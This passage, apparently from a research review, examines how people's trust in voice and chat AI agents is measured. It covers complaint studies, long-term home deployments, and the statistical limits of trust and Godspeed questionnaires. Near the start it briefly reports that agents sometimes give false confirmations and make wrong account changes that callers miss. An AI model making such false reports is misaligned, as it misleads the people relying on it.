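| The agent doesn't understand them | Whether it took down names, codes and dates correctly, and whether it finished the task |
| Long silences and interruptions | Response times and overlaps, from timestamps |
| Long or repetitive answers | Ratings of brevity and progress by another language model |
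| They can't get through to a person | Usually a failure if the agent transfers the call |
| Little or nothing, if they don't notice the error | False statements and wrong changes to an account |

The first complaint, about not being understood, can arise from either mishearing or faulty reasoning, because both can feel the same to a caller. Ray and colleagues examined tasks that a text model completed but voice agents failed, even with clean audio. Reasoning errors were the most common cause, accounting for 13 of the 43 errors. In noisier calls, reasoning and transcription errors were equally common.

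The fourth row shows a real disagreement about what a good agent does. More than half of Parloa's respondents had tried to bypass a bot, and 44 percent of those had shouted "human" or "person". Meyer and colleagues designed every call so that the agent could resolve it, and an agent that transfers the caller instead normally fails. For a woman unsure about two medicines, an agent that put her through to a pharmacist would deserve more trust than one that kept her on the line, but it would score lower on a benchmark built this way.

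Complaints are an unreliable way to find the errors in the last row, which are the errors that overreliance depends on. A developer who fixed only what customers complained about could end up with an agent that was quick, concise and polite but still gave false confirmations.

### Trust over months of use

In *Exploring Interactions Between Trust, Anthropomorphism, and Relationship Development in Voice Assistants*, Seymour and Van Kleek (2021) surveyed 500 British voice assistant owners through a paid research panel, before the assistants had large language models. Their main analysis covered the 328 who had Alexa. They adapted a scale for human relationships, with statements such as "If Alexa were a person, I think we'd get on with each other".

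Trust in Alexa was strongly correlated with this sense of relationship (r = 0.58) and less so with seeing Alexa as human-like (r = 0.31). It was also correlated with trust in Amazon (r = 0.48), so some of what looks like a response to the voice may reflect people's opinion of the company. These correlations don't show causation, since people who are generally warm or trusting might score high on every measure.

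Seymour and Van Kleek expected people to trust Alexa more the longer they had owned it, but found almost no correlation (r = −0.006). With 328 people, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.11 to 0.10, which rules out anything but a weak link. Trust could still have changed over time, with some owners gaining it while others lost it. The study also included only current owners, so it missed people who had lost trust and thrown their speaker out.

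How often people use an assistant may matter more for trust than how long they have had it. *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025) surveyed university students and found that frequent users trusted ChatGPT more, while students who reported a better understanding of language models trusted it less. The link between frequent use and trust fits Lee and See's feedback loop between the two, but a single survey can't show which came first.

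Following the same people for weeks avoids some of these problems. For *Situated Understanding of Errors in Older Adults' Interactions with Voice Assistants* (2024), researchers put Alexa speakers in the homes of 15 older adults for four weeks, with a custom device that recorded every exchange and the ten seconds after it. The recordings capture what people mutter when an answer is wrong, including errors they would have forgotten by the time of an interview. Many errors occurred because Alexa misjudged what the user wanted. *From Our Lab to Their Homes* (2024), based on a similar month-long deployment, lists realism and the chance to see attitudes change among the benefits of such studies. Tang and Suzuki (2026) left Echo Dots with 13 older people living alone for eight weeks, but mainly studied usefulness and companionship.

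There is little long-term evidence on trust in the commercial agents of 2026. Xu and colleagues describe two large or long studies in their November review, and neither was about trust. In one, researchers logged the voice commands of 15 older adults for 18 months to look for signs of cognitive change. In the other, a field experiment in hiring, a voice agent interviewed real applicants. Using the agent led to more job offers, more people starting work and better retention, with no measured loss of productivity. The applicants had a great deal at stake, but their task was to answer questions, so they did not have to decide whether to believe what the agent told them.

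Xu and colleagues point out that repeated success could lead users either to rely on an agent appropriately or to delegate too much to it. They suggest following the same users over time while recording what the agent did. A researcher could then see whether a customer who stopped checking her account after three months had good reason to stop.

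## Why questionnaires can fail to tell agents apart

Most of the studies described so far measured trust with questionnaires, and the results can look contradictory. In a 2024 experiment, people rated some voices as far more human-like than others but trusted the agents about equally. In a 2025 driving study, people trusted one agent more than another but did not rate it as significantly more human-like or feel significantly safer with it.

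Part of the explanation is that trust, human-likeness and felt safety can change independently. Most of the rest is sample size. The 2024 experiment had enough participants to show that any difference in trust was small, but the driving study had too few to show the same for human-likeness or felt safety.

### What the trust scales measure

Jian, Bisantz and Drury published a widely used scale for trust in automation in 2000. People rate 12 statements from 1 to 7, including "I am wary of the system" and "The system is dependable". Körber's 2018 questionnaire has 19 statements, about topics such as the system's reliability and its developers' intentions. Three of them concern a person's general readiness to trust automation, which hardly depends on the agent. Including those three in the average tends to make the measured difference between two agents smaller.

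Madsen and Gregor's Human-Computer Trust scale, also from 2000, has five parts: perceived understandability, technical competence, reliability, personal attachment and faith (listed in Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman, 2025, *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*). Faith includes believing the system's advice without knowing for certain that it is correct. This is sensible if the agent is nearly always right and dangerous if it is often wrong, but the score is the same in both cases. A trust questionnaire alone cannot measure calibration, because calibration also depends on how often the agent is right.

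The distinction between cognitive and affective trust comes from a scale that McAllister published in 1995 to measure trust between colleagues. The cognitive items cover a colleague's professionalism and track record, while the affective items include being able to talk freely to the colleague about problems at work and knowing that they will want to listen.

*Trusting Your AI Agent Emotionally and Cognitively* (Shang, Hsieh and Shah, 2024) introduces a questionnaire for measuring trust in AI. People rate an agent by placing it between pairs of opposite words. Eighteen pairs measure cognitive trust, such as unreliable–reliable and incompetent–competent, and nine measure affective trust, such as apathetic–empathetic, rude–cordial and indifferent–responsive. Because of that last pair, a slow agent could score lower on affective trust just because people find it unresponsive, even if they feel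 no less at ease with it.

Researchers usually report how well a scale's items agree as Cronbach's alpha. If k items have an average correlation of r with one another, then approximately

α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

By convention, an alpha of 0.7 or more is acceptable. Shang and colleagues obtained 0.98 for cognitive trust and 0.96 for affective trust. But with 18 items, an alpha of 0.98 implies an average correlation of about 0.73 between items, so many of them add little to the others.

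The two kinds of trust also had a correlation of 0.78, which made them hard to separate. In a follow-up, 44 people read two chatbots' replies to a user who felt lonely. ChatGPT had written one set of replies to inspire affective trust and the other not to. The warmer replies raised affective trust by 0.95 points on a seven-point scale, but they also raised cognitive trust by 0.80. People may have thought that warmth made the advice better, which is reasonable when the problem is loneliness, or they may have liked the chatbot and rated it higher on everything. Either way, a higher cognitive trust score doesn't prove that people noticed more accurate answers.

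### The Godspeed questionnaire

The Godspeed scales also use pairs of opposite words, and people rate the agent from 1 to 5 between each pair. The table gives examples and the range of alphas that Haresamudram and colleagues found across the eight groups in their 2024 experiment.

| Scale | Examples of items | Cronbach's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropomorphism | Fake–natural, machinelike–humanlike, moving rigidly–moving elegantly | 0.75 to 0.85 |
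| Animacy | Dead–alive, mechanical–organic, apathetic–responsive | 0.72 to 0.86 |
| Likeability | Unfriendly–friendly, awful–nice | 0.86 to 0.95 |
| Perceived intelligence | Incompetent–competent, foolish–sensible | 0.81 to 0.92 |
| Perceived safety | Anxious–relaxed, agitated–calm, quiescent–surprised | 0.59 to 0.74 |

Perceived safety is the least reliable of the five scales. Its alpha fell below 0.7 in six of the eight groups, while the alphas for overall human trust and technology trust in the same experiment were between 0.89 and 0.95. *How Can I Assist You Today?* (Tarlan and Erdal, 2024) reports that Bartneck, one of the questionnaire's creators, reviewed its record in 2023 and found it consistently reliable except for perceived safety. The scale's last pair of words may be part of the problem, because "quiescent" is a rare word and the pair puts the calm end first, unlike the other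 two.

Haresamudram and colleagues attribute the low alphas for perceived safety to the scale having only three items, since alpha is sensitive to the number of items. Their explanation is largely consistent with the formula for alpha. The average alpha for perceived safety was 0.66, which implies an average correlation of about 0.40 between the items. Five items with the same average correlation would have an alpha of about 0.77, not far below the average of 0.81 for anthropomorphism.

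Low reliability makes differences between agents harder to detect, whatever its cause. If the reliability is 0.66, a true difference of 0.50 standard deviations will appear as about 0.41, because random error spreads the scores out. A study then needs about 50% more people to detect it.

### When human-likeness differs but trust does not

Haresamudram and colleagues recruited 800 people to watch a three-minute video of a woman planning a holiday with a travel assistant called Otto. Otto was either a smart speaker or a humanoid robot, and it spoke in one of four voices: a man's recorded voice, the same recording with robotic effects, a recent AI voice, or an older text-to-speech voice from Apple. Each person saw one of the eight combinations. Otto used the same words and completed the task every time.

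Thirty-two people remarked that the recording with robotic effects was unclear, weird or unpleasant, and nobody made such remarks about the other voices. Haresamudram and colleagues therefore left that recording out of their main analysis, and the table covers the other three voices. The percentages, calculated from the test statistics, are the share of the variation in ratings that voice explained.

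| What people rated | Variation explained by voice | p-value for voice | p-value for body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropomorphism | 12.8% | < 0.001 | 0.015 |
| Animacy | 8.3% | < 0.001 | 0.258 |
| Likeability | 2.0% | 0.002 | 0.548 |
| Perceived safety | 1.1% | 0.036 | 0.884 |
| Technology trust | 1.0% | 0.051 | 0.221 |
| Human trust | 0.4% | 0.296 | 0.852 |
| Perceived intelligence | 0.4% | 0.304 | 0.692 |

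Voice had a large effect on how human-like Otto seemed but little or no effect on trust. The body mattered less than the voice, and people unexpectedly rated the speaker as more human-like than the robot. Haresamudram and colleagues suggest that the robot's appearance may have led people to expect more than the robot could do.

Voice explained almost the same small share of the variation in perceived safety and technology trust, so p-values on either side of 0.05 are not good evidence that it affected only perceived safety. The technology trust result also depended on leaving out the unpleasant voice. With that voice included, the p-value was 0.039, although no two voices differed significantly in pairwise comparisons. The result for human trust is firmer because it was not significant in either analysis.

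Trust scores may have been similar because Otto did its job perfectly and the viewers had nothing to lose if it hadn't. The median score was also already 6 out of 7 in most groups, which left little room for a better voice to raise it. The experiment shows that a natural voice adds little trust to an agent that has just succeeded at an easy task, but it didn't test what happens when the agent makes a mistake.

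### When trust differs but human-likeness does not

*ChatGPT on the Road* (Bond, Choe and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite pattern. Forty people drove three routes of about 15 minutes each in a moving simulator, once without an agent, once with a scripted agent and once with an agent that used ChatGPT. Each route had four hazards or annoyances, such as a child in the road or a car honking from behind. After each one, both agents made the same sympathetic remark in the same synthetic voice. Only the ChatGPT agent could hold a conversation, which drivers could start by saying "Hey, CARA".

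The table gives the average ratings. The intervals are approximate because they were calculated as if the two sets of ratings came from different people.

| What drivers rated | Scripted agent | ChatGPT agent | Difference (approximate 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affective trust | 2.63 | 3.77 | 1.14 (0.49 to 1.79) |
| Cognitive trust | 4.64 | 4.82 | 0.18 (−0.43 to 0.79) |
| Anthropomorphism | 2.61 | 2.87 | 0.26 (−0.20 to 0.72) |
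| Animacy | 2.62 | 3.07 | 0.45 (0.00 to 0.90) |
| Likeability | 3.75 | 3.97 | 0.22 (−0.15 to 0.59) |
| Perceived intelligence | 3.51 | 3.79 | 0.28 (−0.12 to 0.68) |
| Perceived safety | 3.44 | 3.72 | 0.28 (−0.03 to 0.59) |

Of these seven ratings, Bond and colleagues found significant differences only in affective trust (p = 0.001) and animacy (p = 0.023). Cognitive trust barely changed, which seems reasonable because the ChatGPT agent did not adequately handle about 35 percent of requests. Some drivers tested it with questions such as what two plus two is, and a few never spoke to it.

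The rise in affective trust may partly reflect the wording of McAllister's scale, which has items about talking freely to the agent and thinking that it wants to listen. A driver can't do either with an agent that only plays set remarks, so the scripted agent would score badly on these items even if drivers found it pleasant. The animacy scale has a similar problem, because its items inert–interactive and apathetic–responsive come close to describing the one thing the researchers changed.

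On the Robotic Social Attributes Scale, the same drivers rated the ChatGPT agent as significantly more competent (5.03 against 4.29, p = 0.010). Godspeed's perceived intelligence scale, which includes an incompetent–competent item, showed no significant difference. With the same agents and drivers, whether the study found a difference in competence depended on the questionnaire. The three questionnaires produced ten ratings to compare, and a strict correction for ten tests would require p < 0.005. Only affective trust would pass.

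### How large a difference can go unnoticed

The driving study's result for perceived safety shows why a null result doesn't prove that two agents are alike. Each average has a standard error of 0.11, which indicates how far it is likely to be from the true value by chance. For two separate groups of 40 people, the calculation is

standard error of the difference = √(0.11² + 0.11²) = 0.156

95% interval = 0.28 ± 1.99 × 0.156 = −0.03 to 0.59

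The true difference could be zero, but it could also be more than half a point on a five-point scale.

The interval should be narrower if drivers who felt calm with one agent also tended to feel calm with the other. If the two ratings had a correlation of 0.5, the interval would run from about 0.06 to 0.50 and exclude zero. Bond and colleagues took account of the pairing in their test and found no significant difference. The correlation was therefore probably lower than 0.5, although their test used ranks instead of averages and could give a different answer.

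A study's minimum detectable effect is the smallest true difference that it has a good chance of finding, usually 80 percent. It is roughly

minimum detectable effect = 2.8 × standard error of the difference

where 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the usual significance threshold, and 0.84, for the 80 percent chance. For perceived safety this is 2.8 × 0.156, or about 0.44 points. If the true difference were 0.28, a study with this standard error would miss it more than half the time. To have an 80 percent chance of finding it with separate groups, researchers would need about 97 people in each.

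It's also risky to infer that two effects differ because one is significant and the other isn't. The agents in the driving study differed by about 0.78 standard deviations on affective trust and 0.40 on perceived safety. If those estimates are independent, the gap between them has a 95 percent interval of about −0.24 to 1.00, which includes zero. The study is good evidence that affective trust rose, but it doesn't establish that it rose more than perceived safety.

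To show that two agents are nearly the same, researchers need an equivalence test. They first choose the largest difference they would regard as unimportant, preferably before they collect any data. If they choose half a point, they then test whether they can rule out differences above 0.5 and below −0.5, by checking that the 90 percent interval lies entirely between those limits. In the driving study, the approximate interval is 0.02 to 0.54 for perceived safety and −0.13 to 0.65 for anthropomorphism, so neither measure passes, because both intervals extend above 0.5.

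Haresamudram and colleagues' trust results are better evidence that the voices were equivalent. They had nearly 200 people for each voice, so a comparison of two voices could detect a difference of about 0.3 points on the seven-point scale. Their test statistics imply that the largest gap between any two of the three main voices was at most about 0.2 points for human trust and 0.25 for technology trust. Even with gaps that large, the 90 percent confidence intervals stay below half a point. These figures are rough because the researchers transformed some scores before testing them. Half a point is also a fairly generous limit, and the data couldn't establish equivalence within a quarter of a point.

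Swoopes and colleagues had only 19 participants, nearly all of them students. Each read GPT-4's answers to one question in three formats: a single answer, ten answers, and ten answers with their similarities highlighted. They found no significant differences in trust or anthropomorphism between the formats. Even with all 19 participants in one analysis, a difference would have to be about 0.7 standard deviations for the study to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it.

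The interviews suggest another reason for the null result. One participant said that ten answers gave "a little bit more confirmation", while another said that frequent disagreement between answers would reduce their trust. If some people trust the system more and others less, the average can stay the same.

### Whether the scales measure different things

The clearest evidence that trust and human-likeness can change separately comes from typed chat. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) had 115 people question a chatbot running on Google's Gemini 2.0. For 58 of them, the researchers instructed the chatbot to show minimal, medium or maximal warmth and competence, in all nine combinations. For the other 57, they varied cognitive empathy (understanding what the user thinks) and affective empathy (sharing what the user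 feels). After every two exchanges, people rated from 1 to 7 how human-like the chatbot was and how much they trusted it.

| Change from minimal to maximal | Effect on trust | Effect on human-likeness |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | +2.31 | Not significant |
| Warmth | +0.60 | +1.31 |
| Cognitive empathy | +0.50 | +0.37 |
| Affective empathy | Not significant | +0.49 |

The chatbot's competence had a very large effect on how much people trusted it but no detectable effect on how human-like they rated it. A small sample is unlikely to explain this difference, because the comparison could have detected a change in human-likeness of about 0.4 points. People also rated the chatbot as more human-like when they discussed relationships or a healthy lifestyle than when they discussed biology or history, but they did not trust it significantly more. Two studies of the same agent could therefore report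 different human-likeness ratings because their participants did different tasks.

Ratings of trust and human-likeness are not fully independent, since warmth increased both. Kadambi and colleagues also used only one question for each, and a chatbot instructed to be minimally competent is an extreme comparison. Still, the direction of the results fits other findings with speech. When Cohn and colleagues added a voice to written answers, the system seemed more human but not detectably more trustworthy overall. In Westby and colleagues' puzzle experiment, true clues raised trust by 14 points out of 24 but raised human-likeness by only about 1 point out of 20 on average. Changing the voice should mainly affect ratings of human-likeness, and changing the quality of the answers should mainly affect trust.

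### Items that suit robots better than voices

Some Godspeed items make little sense for an agent without a body. Bond and colleagues hid their equipment behind the driver's seat, so drivers had nothing to look at when they judged whether the agent moved rigidly or elegantly. They could guess, choose the middle of the scale, or answer as if the question were about speech. All of these would tend to make a real difference between agents harder to detect.

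One questionnaire item can greatly change the gap between two agents' scores. In Tarlan and Erdal's study, ten students asked for advice from Nao, a small humanoid robot, and Jack, a human-looking avatar on a screen. Nao averaged 3.22 for anthropomorphism and Jack 3.02, a gap of 0.20. Nao scored higher on fake–natural (3.7 against 2.9), but Jack scored higher on moving elegantly (3.6 against 3.1), which partly cancelled Nao's lead. Without the movement item, the gap would have been 0.38, nearly double, though neither gap is reliable with only ten people.

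The animacy items had low internal consistency in this study, with alphas of 0.30 for Nao and 0.38 for Jack. Nao scored 4.5 for being interactive and 2.8 for being organic. Both ratings are sensible for a talking machine, but their average is a poor measure of either quality. Language models may make this problem worse, because they let plainly mechanical agents respond almost as readily as a person.

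Poor fit can't explain everything, however. If the items confused people rating a bodiless agent, their answers should have been less consistent for Haresamudram and colleagues' speaker than for the robot. But the average alpha for anthropomorphism was nearly the same, at 0.80 for the speaker and 0.82 for the robot. The scale also clearly distinguished an old synthetic voice from a newer one. In the driving study, both agents had the same voice, so a scale that responds mainly to voice had little difference to detect.

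### Agents that share a language model

Two agents may get similar trust ratings because they give equally good answers. In *Botson*, Abu-raddaha, Bellaire and colleagues (2026) asked six people to solve a small crossword with help from a robot, Botson, and a voice-only version of ChatGPT. Both agents used GPT-4o. Participants' average rating of which one they trusted more to give correct or useful answers was neutral, at 3.00 on a scale from 1 to 5. Abu-raddaha and colleagues attribute the neutral rating to the shared model.

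If that explanation is right, the questionnaire worked, because people had no reason to trust one agent's answers more than the other's and their ratings reflected that. They did find the voice-only agent more helpful (4.33 against 2.83), and some said the conversation flowed better, especially because its voice sounded more natural. But an average of 3.00 could also mean that half the group strongly preferred one agent and half the other, and six people are too few to support any firm conclusion.

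Agents that share a model can also get different ratings. Nao and Jack both used GPT-3 with almost identical instructions, yet the students gave Nao 4.06 for perceived intelligence and Jack 3.56. The body or the voice may have influenced the ratings, but the two agents also used different speech recognisers and generated new answers each time, so one may have given better advice. Haresamudram and colleagues used a fixed script, so every version of Otto performed equally well, which makes their null result for trust easier to interpret.

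### Feeling safe and getting safe answers

People can evidently feel uneasy with a voice on the phone even though it can't physically hurt them, so the perceived safety scale can still show differences between voice agents. Drivers' average scores were 3.44 and 3.72 out of 5, well below the maximum. Perceived safety also varied with Otto's voice and was lowest for the unpleasant one.

A more serious problem is that people use this scale to rate their own emotional state, which the agent only partly influences. A driver who has just braked for a child may feel anxious whatever the agent says. Such events would happen with both agents, so they would not favour either, but they would add random variation that makes a real difference harder to detect.

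Feeling calm is also a poor guide to whether an answer is safe. If the agent wrongly told the woman with the cold that she could take both medicines, she might rate herself as relaxed and calm. If it correctly warned her that a decongestant could raise her blood pressure, she might rate herself as anxious. The dangerous answer would then score higher for perceived safety than the correct one. Something similar may have happened in Becker and colleagues' Battleship experiment, where players perceived the robot with the natural voice as safer and were more likely to rely on it despite its bad advice.

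Jian and colleagues' scale comes closer to the question, because it includes the statement that the system's actions will have a harmful outcome. But the woman would probably disagree with that statement too, since she doesn't know that the answer is wrong. To find out whether the agent's answers are safe to follow, researchers have to check them, for instance with a pharmacist.
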